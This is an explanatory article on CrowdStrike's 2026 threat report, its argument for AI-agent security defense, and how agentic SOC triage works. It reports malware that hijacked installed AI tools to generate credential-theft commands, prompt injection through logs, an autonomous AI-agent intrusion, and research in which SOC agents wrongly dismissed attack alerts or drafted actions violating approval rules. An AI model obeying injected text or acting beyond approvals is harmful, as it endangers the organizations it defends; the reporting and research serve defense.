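# CrowdStrike's case for AI-powered defense after its 2026 Global Threat Report

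## The report, the company and how an intrusion is stopped

CrowdStrike is an American cybersecurity company that sells software and services for detecting and stopping intrusions into computer networks. Its annual *Global Threat Report* covers the attackers it watched during the previous twelve months. In the 2026 edition, published on 24 February, CrowdStrike also argues that intruders now move so fast, partly because they use AI, that defenders have to work "at machine speed" and hand some of the job to AI agents. These agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps without constant human direction.

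CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports in its headline figures that criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first system they entered to a second, an interval CrowdStrike calls breakout time. The fastest took 27 seconds, and attacks by groups that use AI rose 89% in a year. CrowdStrike classes intrusions for money as "eCrime", separate from those by states and activists, and uses "AI-enabled adversary" for a group that it has seen using AI somewhere in its operations.

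### The company and its data

CrowdStrike was founded in 2011 and is based in Austin, Texas. Its main product is the Falcon platform, which customers subscribe to by module. The platform has 33 modules, according to CrowdStrike's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. Most modules use the same sensor, a small program that the customer installs on each computer and cloud server. The sensor blocks some attacks on the spot and sends a running record of events, known as telemetry, to CrowdStrike's cloud.

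Two other products matter for the argument about AI. Charlotte AI is CrowdStrike's set of AI agents and chat tools, which the company describes as making "autonomous security decisions within customer-defined guardrails". Falcon Complete is a managed service in which CrowdStrike's staff watch a customer's systems day and night and deal with attacks. According to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026), which summarizes a company filing of 23 November, CrowdStrike's revenue in the latest quarter was $1.58 billion, up 28% on the year before, and it had agreed to buy Zscaler, another cloud security company, with its own shares.

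Counter Adversary Operations, a division of the same business, produces the threat report. Its Intelligence team identifies and tracks attacker groups, and its OverWatch team searches customers' telemetry for intruders that the automatic defenses have missed. CrowdStrike's incident responders, whom organizations call in during or after a break-in, supply further cases. The teams give each attacker group a code name that includes an animal for its origin or motive, such as Spider for criminal groups, Panda for Chinese groups and Bear for Russian groups. They named 24 new groups in 2025, bringing the total to 281.

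CrowdStrike (2026) says on the report's web page that the findings come from its "proprietary threat intelligence gathered in 2025", so outsiders cannot repeat the counts. The counts also describe CrowdStrike's customers, who are not a random sample, and they are weakest where the company has no sensor. Its analysts acknowledge this limit in places, writing for example that limited visibility kept them from establishing exactly how one Chinese group broke into the same make of VPN appliance over two years.

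The report contains timelines of real intrusions, accurate to the second, that few organizations outside the security industry could assemble, but it is also a brochure. The recommendations fill pages 48 and 49, and a catalogue of CrowdStrike's products and services runs from page 50 to page 57. The catalogue has something for sale for nearly every recommendation, including AI agents for analysts. Carahsoft, a distributor to US government agencies, circulates a copy with an extra opening page of links on how to buy. Readers of the 2024 edition had to agree that CrowdStrike (2024) could contact them and share their details with its partners.

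CrowdStrike's publicity is also less precise than its research. The analysts counted 42% more zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers exploit before they are publicly disclosed) than in the year before. In the press release, CrowdStrike (2026) reported this as "42% of vulnerabilities were exploited before public disclosure", which is a different and much more alarming claim. Any figure from the company is worth checking against the report.

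### An ordinary intrusion

Punk Spider was the busiest ransomware group in CrowdStrike's 2025 telemetry, with 198 intrusions. Others call it Akira, after its ransomware. FBI and CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2024), a joint advisory that the agencies and several European partners updated in November 2025, independently describes the group's methods. A typical case goes roughly as follows.

Intruders often get in through a virtual private network (VPN), the service employees use to connect from outside, at a company that requires only a password to log in. They use a stolen or guessed password, which they may have bought from a broker who specializes in such access. Sometimes they exploit an unpatched flaw in the VPN product instead.

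One ordinary account rarely gives intruders enough access, so they look for accounts with more. They collect passwords and login tokens from the first machine's memory, map the network, and create new accounts with administrator rights. In some cases the agencies found one called "itadm", a name an IT department might use. The intruders also commonly try to turn off the security software at this point.

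The intruders then spread from the first system to others, which is called lateral movement. They use an administrator's login to open remote sessions on those machines through AnyDesk, LogMeIn and similar programs that support staff use every day. Breakout time is the time between first access and the first lateral movement.

The last stage is theft and usually encryption. The group compresses the files it wants and copies them to cloud storage or its own server, in some incidents just over two hours after getting in. Then it encrypts the victim's systems, deletes the recovery copies that Windows keeps, and leaves a ransom note. The victim risks both losing the data and having it published. By late September 2025 the group had made about $244 million this way.

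Some groups steal data without first spreading through the network. Chatty Spider, which preys on law firms, takes only what it can reach from the first machine and its shared folders, so there is no breakout to time. In one case CrowdStrike describes, a caller talked an employee into granting access through Quick Assist, Microsoft's remote-help tool. Less than three minutes later the intruder started a file-transfer program, but a firewall blocked it. Ten seconds after that the intruder was opening Google Drive, and the copying began shortly after the four-minute mark. In August 2026 CrowdStrike (2026) reported that another group, Snarky Spider, had gone from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes.

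### From event to containment

OverWatch caught the law-firm intruder before the copying was complete, but according to the timeline, the attempt didn't end until an hour and 25 minutes after the call. Following a response from the beginning helps show where such time goes.

To detect intrusions, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records events on each computer where it is installed, such as program launches, logins and network connections. CrowdStrike's sensor is one example. EDR doesn't record activity on computers that lack it. In mid-2025 the criminal group Scattered Spider persuaded a company's help desk to reset an employee's password, read the company's network documents online, found the password to the system that runs its virtual machines, and copied the master database of user accounts. This took three hours, and the intruders touched only one computer with EDR.

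They did leave traces elsewhere, in the records of the login service, the document store and the virtual-machine system. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from many sources like these into one place, where an analyst or a detection rule can search them together. CrowdStrike says customers of its SIEM can detect the trick by feeding in the virtual-machine logs.

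Rules and statistical models then pick out events that look wrong and raise an alert. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a later CrowdStrike publication as saying that the company's threat hunters get more than 14 million leads a day and send customers more than 36,000 notifications a year. That is roughly 140,000 leads for every notification, so software already does nearly all of the discarding.

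The remaining alerts go to the security operations center (SOC), the team and tools that monitor an organization's systems. An analyst there starts with triage, deciding which alerts are real attacks and which of those to handle first. Few small organizations can staff a SOC through the night, so many pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which an outside team does the triage and much of the work that follows. CrowdStrike's MDR service is called Falcon Complete.

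The analyst then investigates the alert. If it concerns a new administrator account, the analyst tries to find out who created it, from which machine, where that person had logged in from, and what the account has done since. This means searching the SIEM and EDR records, comparing the results with the organization's normal activity, and perhaps calling the employee. By the end, the analyst should know whether this is an intrusion and how far it has spread.

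Then someone has to decide whether to act, because action has a price. Cutting off a payroll server stops the intruder and the payroll.

Containment can be quick. The SOC uses the EDR software to isolate a machine from the rest of the network, and the login service to disable an account and end its open sessions. Security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) software links these steps, so that one confirmed alert can lock the account, isolate the machine and notify the people on call. SOAR software follows a sequence written in advance, whereas an AI agent works out its next step from what it has found so far. CrowdStrike wants agents especially for the slower work in the middle of the process, where people now read and compare records.

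Intruders know about these defenses and attack them. Akira's operators uninstall EDR software where they can. A group called Blockade Spider took over an information-security employee's account, opened the victim's EDR console and found a rule that suppressed alerts for certain users in one folder. The group widened the rule to cover everyone, so it could keep its tools there without triggering alerts.

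### Detections without malware

In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware. The share has risen every year since 2020, when it was 51%. It was 62% in 2021, 71% in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 79% in 2024.

In an article about an earlier edition of the report, CPO Magazine quotes CrowdStrike's definition of a malware-free attack as one whose initial tactic leaves no file or fragment of a file on the disk. That includes logging in with a stolen password and running malicious code only in memory. Because the definition covers only the initial tactic, an Akira intrusion that begins with a stolen VPN password is malware-free even though it ends in ransomware, if CrowdStrike still counts this way.

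The number of malware attacks could grow even as the share of detections without malware rises. Part of the increase in that share may also come from products CrowdStrike has added to monitor logins, cloud services and online applications. Intruders seldom need malware there, so detections from these products would raise the percentage. Comparisons further back are even less reliable because CrowdStrike's 39% figure for 2017 was a share of attacks, not detections.

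Evidence independent of CrowdStrike still shows that the practice behind the number is real. CISA, FBI and HHS's *#StopRansomware* (2025), an advisory on the Medusa ransomware updated in August 2026, draws on FBI investigations as recent as April 2026. Medusa's operators rely heavily on tools that come with Windows and on legitimate remote-access software, and they may choose whichever remote-access program the victim already uses.

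Intruders who work without malware can evade traditional antivirus software, which compares files with a list of known bad ones. Defenders then have to look for suspicious behavior instead. But administrators also log in at odd hours, take control of other people's machines, create accounts and move large amounts of data, and an intruder with an administrator's password does the same things with the same programs. Each event may look normal on its own, and a rule that flagged every one would overwhelm the SOC with alerts about its own colleagues.

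So a defender has to judge by context, such as whether this person normally works from that country, whether anyone requested the new account, and whether the remote session began a minute after a password reset. These judgments take time, and they sometimes flag legitimate activity or miss an intrusion. CrowdStrike uses the 82% figure commercially, citing it in its annual report's list of competing products' failings as proof that a defense centered on malware will leave its owner exposed.

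## What CrowdStrike recommends and why

CrowdStrike ends the report with seven recommendations, each of which responds to attacks described earlier. It argues for AI defense mostly in the foreword, the press release and later statements by its executives. An organization could follow nearly all of the recommendations without accepting that argument.

### The seven recommendations

CrowdStrike's first recommendation is to secure the AI systems an organization uses or builds. In August 2025 an unidentified attacker uploaded poisoned copies of Nx, a set of programming tools, to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Once on a victim's computer, the code used AI tools already installed there, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing login secrets and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded at more than 90 customers that were running the poisoned code. The company advises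 organizations to monitor employees' use of AI tools, restrict access to them, and classify data so that sensitive files don't leak. It also advises those that build their own AI systems to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a system's input to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

CrowdStrike's next recommendations cover identity, meaning the accounts and login systems that determine who may do what, and software as a service (SaaS), meaning applications such as Microsoft 365 that a supplier runs and customers reach through a browser. The Russian group Cozy Bear spent days chatting with staff of American nongovernmental organizations while posing as people they knew, then sent them links to Microsoft's real login page. Victims who logged in and sent back the resulting web address gave the group a code that let it in. CrowdStrike recommends phishing-resistant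 multi-factor authentication, minimal permissions for the accounts that software uses, and monitoring for unusual use of accounts and login tokens. Phishing-resistant methods mostly work by checking that the site is genuine, so they may not stop an attack like this one, which used the real login page. A different control hindered an intruder at one organization in August 2025. Only enrolled devices could open email, and the intruder spent hours over three days trying to get around that rule.

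CrowdStrike also wants organizations to remove "cross-domain blind spots", the gaps between the kinds of systems they monitor. Blockade Spider, for example, typically enters through an unpatched firewall or VPN, secures its access through the cloud login service, and then steals and encrypts data on the servers that run virtual machines. It also creates mail rules to keep security alerts from reaching employees. Different teams often watch these systems, so each may notice one odd event without recognizing it as part of an intrusion. CrowdStrike recommends bringing the telemetry together in a SIEM, correlating events across systems, and automating "enrichment", in which software adds to each alert what analysts already know about its details, such as an internet address.

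Attackers also get in through software suppliers. In February 2025 the North Korean group Pressure Chollima used a malicious programming project to break into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, a service for managing cryptocurrency. The group used the developer's credentials to alter Safe{Wallet}'s web application so that a routine transfer by one customer, the exchange Bybit, went to the group instead. It stole $1.46 billion and then restored the original code. CrowdStrike recommends hardening developers' machines, requiring digital signatures on code, checking the outside packages a program depends on, and assessing suppliers.

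For firewalls, VPN appliances and other "edge" devices that face the internet, CrowdStrike recommends quick patching, logging, and segmentation, which divides a network so that a break-in at the edge doesn't open up the rest. Elsewhere in the report, its analysts set a deadline of 72 hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw, but in their own cases attackers sometimes struck within that time. Chinese groups began exploiting one web-software flaw, React2Shell, two days after researchers disclosed it, and another flaw after three days. In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported that, for flaws with public demonstration code, 88% of the exploitation it saw came within 48 hours of the code's release. Other victims had far longer to act, since the Chinese group Warp Panda was still getting into American firms in mid-2025 through VPN flaws whose catalogue numbers date from 2023 and 2024.

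Threat hunting means searching for intruders without waiting for an alert, and CrowdStrike wants hunters to start from intelligence about which groups are likely to attack them and how. In October 2025, its OverWatch team found the genuine update program of Notepad++, a text editor, delivering malware to organizations in Central America and South Asia. Only about 0.1% of the organizations updating the editor at the time received it. CrowdStrike also says organizations must give their staff "specialized AI agents" to match the speed and scale of attackers who use AI. These agents would help staff study intelligence, hunt for intruders, sort alerts and respond to attacks more quickly.

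Finally, CrowdStrike recommends training employees to recognize tricks such as fake CAPTCHAs and phone calls from impostors. Attackers use fake CAPTCHAs, which imitate the tests that websites use to tell humans from bots, to trick visitors into downloading and running malware themselves. Incidents involving them rose 563% in 2025. CrowdStrike also recommends that security teams practice by talking through an imagined emergency and defending against mock attacks.

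Only the advice on hunting calls for AI agents. Automated enrichment doesn't require them. Protecting AI systems is new work, but much of it applies familiar controls to new software. Most of the other advice is established practice, and some of it is decades old. *Strategy, Not Speed* (Bejtlich, 2014) retells the story of Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who in 1986 tracked intruders in a Californian laboratory's computers who were seeking secrets for the KGB. Stoll's team decided to make passwords expire, delete expired accounts, abolish shared accounts, monitor incoming traffic, set alarms and educate users.

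At the RSA cybersecurity conference in March 2026, CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, told VentureBeat (2026) that defenders "already know what to do" and have known for as long as fifteen years. The long-established advice also fits the conclusion of the company's analysts that AI had so far mainly improved established techniques, without creating new ways to break in. For example, the Russian group Fancy Bear built a language model into its malware to gather files from Ukrainian government bodies, but the analysts judged the result no more effective than ordinary malware.

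### The argument for machine speed

The case for AI rests on the claim that people, even when they follow good advice, now work too slowly. As CrowdStrike's executives and analysts put it, the argument runs as follows:

1. Intrusions now take minutes, and sometimes seconds. In the report's foreword George Kurtz, the chief executive, calls speed "the defining characteristic of intrusion" and writes that the window to detect, decide and respond has narrowed dramatically. He repeated the 29-minute average and the 27-second record in his RSA keynote.
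2. People can't analyze events that quickly on their own. "Human-only analysis struggles to keep pace," CrowdStrike's analysts write. Zaitsev went further, telling VentureBeat there was "almost no conceivable way" for security teams to keep up without "agentic assistance".
3. AI lets defenders work faster and on a larger scale. Adam Meyers, who heads Counter Adversary Operations, made this point in IT Brew's *The AI attack surface is increasing, but so is scalable AI-powered defense*, published on 5 March 2026.
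4. Defense must therefore run at machine speed. Kurtz draws this conclusion in the foreword, and in the press release CrowdStrike quotes Meyers as saying that security teams "must operate faster than the adversary to win".

"Machine speed" can mean that AI agents gather evidence and compare records while a person decides what to do, or that the agents also act. CrowdStrike's analysts seem to mean the first when they describe their own new tools as "designed to support human analysts by automating time-intensive steps". Kurtz goes further and calls in his foreword for a platform that can "reason and act at the speed of the adversary". Cristian Rodriguez, a field chief technology officer at CrowdStrike, told Higgins in *AI arms race continues, with attackers and defenders vying for position* that defenders could already "have the AI model act on your behalf".

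The premises support the modest version fairly directly. An analyst who receives a finished investigation after two minutes has a reasonable chance of beating an intruder who needs 29 minutes. But an agent that finishes in ten seconds gains very little against the 27-second intruder if it then waits for someone to read the result. The more weight CrowdStrike puts on its fastest cases, the more its argument favors letting software act alone, and none of the premises concerns whether that is safe.

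The premises also don't fully support the conclusion, because a defender who can't respond faster might still be able to slow the intruder down. In the law-firm intrusion by Chatty Spider, a firewall blocked the first attempt to copy files out without any analysis. The device rule that obstructed Cozy Bear for three days had been set in advance. Segmentation also slows intruders by giving them more barriers to cross before they reach anything valuable. These controls can fail, and the law-firm intruder soon found a way around the firewall, so a quick response still matters. But much of CrowdStrike's own advice is about making intrusions harder or slower, and an organization that does this well has more time to respond than the averages suggest.

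Faster analysis matters least in the longest intrusions, such as the one in which Warp Panda stayed inside a victim's network for 22 months. Spies target edge devices partly because these devices often keep few logs and run no EDR software. Even an AI agent that could read a day's telemetry in seconds could not analyze data that a device never sends. In such cases, the advice to turn on logging helps more than speeding up the analysis.

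The appeal to speed isn't new either. Keith Alexander, then head of US Cyber Command, told Congress in March 2012 that cyberattacks "happen at lightning speed", and in the same month the secretary of the Air Force spoke of decisions at "network speed". Bejtlich, who was chief security strategist at the security company FireEye when he collected these statements, thought the preoccupation with speed led officials to neglect lessons from decades of earlier work.

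One of Bejtlich's lessons is that staff can cut off an intruder's access too soon. The first discovery is usually a small part of the intrusion, so staff who follow their natural urge to act at once may remove "the only means by which they can understand the intruder's reach". Staff at Texas A&M University faced this choice in August 1992, after intruders had compromised some of the university's 12,000 Unix computers. They decided to monitor one machine's connections and disconnect it if necessary.

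Few ransomware victims can watch an intruder for long before acting, since their data may be gone within hours. But acting before the full intrusion is known is risky, even when software makes the decision. An agent that isolates one computer within seconds may alert an intruder who still controls three others. Fast containment works best when the investigation before it was equally fast, so the strongest case for AI may be that it speeds up investigation.

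### IT Brew's question

The claim that AI lets defenders scale has less support than the claims about attackers. Caroline Nihill opens her IT Brew article by asking, "are AI-based defenses keeping up?"

Nihill interviews only Meyers, who said that enterprises relying on AI for defense were beginning to scale "for the first time, really ever", and that AI would help a defender "to operate much quicker". She adds that AI tools allow defenders to keep pace with attackers. She gives no figures for how many attacks such tools have stopped, how long they took or how many false alarms they raised, and she doesn't cite a customer who uses them. The article's only statistic, CrowdStrike's 89% rise in attacks by AI-enabled adversaries, is about attackers, so it doesn't show how quickly defenses are improving.

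Much of the article is about the risks of adopting AI rather than its value for defense. Meyers said companies are adopting AI products in a hurry, often without logging or an audit trail, which gives attackers more targets. The advice Nihill takes from the report also concerns these risks: monitoring employees' use of AI, classifying data, protecting AI systems from prompt injection and vetting suppliers. This advice may be sound, but it is about governing AI and doesn't address how well AI defends a network. Nihill leaves out the one recommendation that addresses her question, which is to give analysts AI agents. She mentions that Microsoft and other large providers use AI to detect malware and anomalies, prevent fraud and summarize incidents, but again gives no results.

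The article's support for AI-powered defense rests on the word of Meyers, an executive at CrowdStrike, which sells it. He may still be right, since he sees more intrusions than almost anyone, and a three-minute news item has little room for evidence. But the article is not an independent source for CrowdStrike's claim.

IT Brew was less optimistic in November 2025, when Higgins interviewed people at three companies and reported that attackers were so far having more success with AI than defenders. Rodriguez said one reason is that attackers aren't constrained by change management, the approvals and scheduled windows that companies require before anyone alters a working system. If a company takes until Thursday to approve a firewall change, the change won't happen any sooner because an AI agent recommended it on Monday morning instead of Monday afternoon.

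David Brauchler of the security consultancy NCC told Higgins that AI was good at spotting things that don't look right, because that is pattern matching. He also said that the help attackers were getting from AI was different from the fully autonomous hacker people had feared. That distinction was soon outdated, because eight months later AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human directing each step.

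### Can AI invert the defender's dilemma?

Security people often speak of a "defender's dilemma", in which the defender must be right every time and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Meyers also told IT Brew that with AI, "you can actually start to invert that".

The dilemma is persuasive because even excellent defenses are likely to fail somewhere when there are enough of them. Suppose an organization has 100 possible ways in, and each one holds against a determined attacker 99% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker gets in nearly two times out of three.

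Others had promised a reversal before Meyers. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) presents AI as the best opportunity to "upend the Defender's Dilemma" and give defenders a decisive advantage. Phil Venables, then Google Cloud's security chief, called the dilemma a "classic truism, if not cliche", and told Cybersecurity Dive soon after the paper that he expected AI to put defenders ahead by a significant margin within three to five years. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, was less optimistic. Its *Tipping the Scales* (2025) accepts that AI has traditionally helped defenders but warns that the newest systems may help attackers more, partly because of the growing cost of running the most capable models.

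Bejtlich (2009) questioned the defender's dilemma in a post on his blog, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*. He accepted that an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organization. But the intruder then leaves traces, and the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators" to begin a response. The chance of discovery rises as the intrusion spreads to more systems.

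The same arithmetic works against an intruder, who has to go unnoticed at every step. If an intrusion takes ten steps and each has a 10% chance of alerting the defender, the intruder has about a 35% chance of completing all ten unnoticed (0.9 to the tenth power). If better analysis raises the chance of detection at each step to 20%, that falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a modest improvement at each step can add up to a large one. This is the strongest argument for what Meyers said, because software that examines far more of the recorded events than people can should catch some of the traces they miss.

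The inversion therefore existed before AI, at least inside the network, and AI might strengthen it. In the original post, Bejtlich named the most important of its conditions, which is visibility. Defenders need it to detect an intruder, but security teams often don't control it because other departments own the computers. Scattered Spider operated almost entirely on systems without EDR, and Blockade Spider silenced the alerts that would have exposed its tools. In such cases, the chances of detection at each step aren't independent and can fall to zero for several steps at once.

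Analysts also have to be able to tell whether a trace is a sign of an attack. Todd Heberlein and his colleagues, who built an early network monitor at the University of California, Davis, reported in 1990 that their biggest concern was unusual activity that "was not obviously an attack". They often lacked the evidence to tell whether it was one. SOC analysts face the same difficulty today with malware-free intrusions. An AI agent can collect the surrounding evidence more quickly, but if it judges badly, it will either dismiss the intruder's one mistake or raise so many false alarms that analysts miss it.

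Detection also has to come early enough for the response to finish before the intruder does. Bejtlich made speed central in a later remark, quoted in Securosis' *Making Bets*: "How fast can you detect and correct failures?" This brings him closer to CrowdStrike than the title of his 2014 paper suggests. Thieves such as Chatty Spider avoid much of the intruder's dilemma by taking few steps and leaving early. With three steps and a 20% chance of detection at each, an intruder escapes notice about half the time. Faster analysis helps against such thieves only if it also leads to earlier containment.

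Responding faster doesn't reduce the number of ways into a company's systems, and Meyers himself says companies are adding more as they adopt AI. Attackers can also use AI to try more of them with less effort. "Invert" is too strong a word because Meyers described a defender who works faster only after the attacker has already succeeded once.

People at CrowdStrike's own conference were still using the old saying six months later. SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026) reports that the analyst Dave Vellante agreed with a point from Kurtz's keynote that attackers keep the edge because they have to be right only once.

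### "Breakout time is over"

Kurtz gave that keynote on 1 September 2026 at Fal.Con, the company's annual conference in Las Vegas. In it he abandoned breakout time, the measure his argument had rested on. CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026* (2026) reports that he recalled presenting average breakout times of 62, 48 and then 29 minutes on similar stages and calling the result machine speed. "We were wrong. I was wrong," he said. It had been "human speed with better tools", and "breakout time is over". He said attacks now happened at "inference speed", the rate at which an AI model produces its output, and left defenders "no time at all".

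CRN's transcript wrongly gives the fastest breakout of 2025 as 27 minutes, with the unit in square brackets as an editor's addition. The report gives 27 seconds, as does Smith (2026) in *CrowdStrike's Fal.Con 2026*, a blog account of the same speech. A record of 27 minutes would also be barely faster than the 29-minute average. VentureBeat made a different mistake in March when it wrote that the response window "shrank from 48 minutes to 27 seconds", comparing the average for 2024 with the fastest case of 2025. The average fell from 48 minutes to 29.

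Kurtz based his claim on the Hugging Face intrusion rather than a new measurement. He read the intrusion as a preview of what criminals would do with similar agents. Krista Case, another analyst who discussed the keynote for SiliconANGLE, called his framing a wake-up call even though such attacks weren't yet happening at scale. CrowdStrike's August press release announcing its *Threat Hunting Report* didn't include an average breakout time, so the public still has no figure for 2026.

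The rest of the company hadn't abandoned the metric either. *CrowdStrike FalCon 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meyers cited the 29 minutes and the 27 seconds at the same conference, and CrowdStrike's web page for the report still advertised the 29-minute average that week. Meyers also described an attack in which a language model drove more than 1,100 commands within minutes. No human could type that fast, but automated defenses could still act in that time.

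In February, Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal of how intrusion has changed", and the CrowdStrike press release linked its fall to AI. Kurtz now describes the same 29 minutes as the pace of human attackers. Both can be true if AI was among the "better tools", but Kurtz is conceding that people still set the pace in the year the report covers. The figure can show that human analysts have less time than they used to, but it is much weaker evidence that they already face opponents working at machine speed.

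Taken literally, his new claim would also undo part of the case for AI agents in the SOC. An agent may need far less time than a person to receive telemetry, investigate and isolate a computer, but it still needs some. Being faster can help a defender who has 29 minutes to respond, but if there is no time at all, only what the organization did beforehand can help.

SafeMind, the product Kurtz launched in the same speech, fits this version of the argument better than his February version. It uses two AI models on a digital copy of a customer's network. One looks for ways to attack the network and the other fixes what the first finds, and they repeat this until no attack route remains. This is a faster way to follow the old advice on patching and permissions, and it would be useful even to an organization that doesn't let AI agents handle live incidents. Rodriguez told Underhill at the conference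 that companies with strong identity controls, vulnerability management and policies start from a "clean room", while AI could quickly magnify the mess at other companies.

Dropping the metric would have another drawback. Breakout time has a definition, and CrowdStrike has published yearly averages going back to 2021, so readers can at least see the trend and ask how the company counted. Kurtz told the audience that he didn't know what would replace it in the next report. On 2 December he said on CNBC that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. That figure doesn't show how long defenders have to respond, and Thoelcke (2026), in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*, reports no definition of "assisted", which could cover anything from an autonomous intrusion to a phishing email that a chatbot had translated.

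CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, proposed at Fal.Con that security teams track their "mean time to defense", the average time it takes to protect an organization once a weakness or threat becomes known. CrowdStrike could publish that figure for customers with and without its AI agents, which would help readers judge the claim that AI lets defenders keep up.

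## How AI-run detection and response works

In an "agentic SOC" (security operations center), AI agents do much of the triage, investigation and response, within limits that people set. CrowdStrike, Cisco and other vendors sell components for these centers. Much of the technology around the agents is older, and vendors tend to call all of it AI.

### Detectors, playbooks and agents

Security products used machine learning long before language models. An anomaly detector learns which sequences of log entries are normal on a network and flags departures from them. Other systems group related alerts or trace which program started which. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods all process evidence by a fixed procedure and don't select what evidence to gather next when the results are inconclusive. For example,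 a detector can give a login a high risk score but can't then check where the employee is.

A playbook is the fixed sequence of steps that SOAR software follows. CrowdStrike's *The Architecture of Agentic Defense* (2026) criticizes playbooks for running the same way however the attack unfolds. This consistency is also their main advantage, because a team can test a playbook beforehand and know what it will do.

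An agent built on a language model receives the alert and a set of tools, such as a search function for the SIEM. It writes a query, uses the result to choose the next one, and stops when it judges that it has enough evidence. It can also explain its conclusion in ordinary language. Because the agent chooses its own steps, it may investigate the same alert differently on another day. Most real systems use a detector to raise the alert, an agent to investigate it and a playbook to carry out the containment.

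### One login, step by step

Suppose someone logs in to a company's VPN at 2:14 a.m. with an accounts clerk's password, from an internet address the clerk has never used. The steps in this invented example follow designs that CrowdStrike and academic researchers have published.

Records of the login arrive from the VPN and the login service in different formats. A data pipeline discards what it classes as noise, converts the rest to a common format and sends it to the SIEM. Detection rules traditionally run only after the records reach the SIEM. In the version CrowdStrike (2026) announced on 2 September, they can run inside the pipeline, so the alert can go out while the records are still in transit. The output is a short alert about a login from a new address outside working hours.

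CrowdStrike warns that one dropped field or a format change at this stage can disable a detection without anyone noticing. If a VPN update renames the field that holds the source address, the rule never fires, and the later agents have nothing to investigate. Filtering is risky too, because someone has to decide what counts as noise before knowing what an investigation will need. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) promises that its certified pipelines drop no "security-relevant data", but data can become relevant long after it is collected, as the clerk's routine logins from last month did tonight.

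Enrichment then adds the country of the address, any earlier attacks that used it, and the clerk's job and usual hours. An address that nobody has reported yet will come back clean, so a clean result is weak evidence of safety. The deciding fact may also be outside the security systems, perhaps in a travel booking in this case. Tsegai and colleagues say that account roles, approved maintenance and change records could settle ambiguous cases.

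A language model then triages the enriched alert. CrowdStrike's triage agent returns a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation. Wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than needlessly escalating one, because a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again, while a needless escalation only takes some of an analyst's time. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack and found that the agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. One agent, which chose each query based on the last result, dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts for which its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An agent that searched for the clerk under the wrong username could close the case for the same reason.

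If triage doesn't dismiss the alert, an orchestrator agent assigns specialist agents to investigate in parallel. The endpoint agent finds that the clerk's laptop has been asleep since six. The identity agent finds several failed logins just before the successful one. The cloud agent looks for new mail rules and unusual downloads and finds none, while the network agent sees the VPN session probing for file servers. Each agent works from the alert and the others' findings in a shared record, and adds its own findings to it. If each search takes two minutes, all four finish in two minutes instead of eight.

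Sharing findings can also spread errors. If the identity agent wrongly records that the clerk is traveling, the other agents may interpret everything they find on that assumption. Tsegai and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents conformed to each other's answers and early mistakes spread through shared state. Intruders also choose some of the text that ends up in logs, so *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) treats telemetry as untrusted input that could carry a prompt injection. A newer problem is that the clerk may have an AI assistant that logs in for them. Zaitsev told VentureBeat that the two look identical in most default logs, though endpoint software can tell them apart by tracing which program launched the browser.

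Researchers have divided the work in other ways. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent chooses the line of investigation, others fetch the evidence and another weighs it. This arrangement produced substantially fewer false positives in experiments than a single agent.

The system then has to turn its findings into a verdict, with reasons an analyst can check. Having an agent review its own work made decisions worse in tests by Tsegai and colleagues. In one method, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. Their system, AIDA, has separate agents do the review. A Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion. An Adversary sees the conclusion and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for flaws. A Judge then decides or asks for more evidence, and has to meet a higher standard to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

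In one run, AIDA received an alert about a successful mail login, one of seven by the same employee in three minutes. The Strategist classified the logins as an attack with 95% confidence because they came too close together for a person. The Adversary countered that all seven came from one internal address with no failed attempts, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert. AIDA averaged 12.7 seconds and about 11 cents per alert, though it had only one SIEM to search.

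In the clerk's case, however, the failed attempts, outside address and sleeping laptop indicate a stolen password, so the proposed response is to end the VPN session and disable the account. An agent can take those steps itself or prepare them for a person to approve. If that conclusion is wrong, the company has locked out an employee, and if it is incomplete, the intruder still has another way in.

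The proposed response may also break the company's rules. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) had language models from two providers draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a financial-sector SOC. A conventional rule-checking program removed 466 actions that violated approval requirements. Adding the same policy text to the prompts moved the two providers' results in opposite directions, which is a good reason to enforce approvals in ordinary code instead of relying on a model to follow instructions.

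### CrowdStrike's own systems

CrowdStrike announced Charlotte AI in 2023 and in February 2025 added its triage agent, which at first handled only endpoint alerts. CrowdStrike trained the agent on past triage decisions by Falcon Complete's analysts and lets customers connect its verdicts to playbooks that, for example, isolate a machine. CrowdStrike (2025) calls this "bounded autonomy", meaning that the customer sets when and how automated actions occur. The company also says the agent saves customers more than 40 hours of work a week on average. It calculated this by multiplying the number of alerts by an estimated five minutes each, so 40 hours means that the agent triaged about 480 alerts. The figure doesn't show that anyone's workload fell by 40 hours, because analysts may still spend time checking the verdicts.

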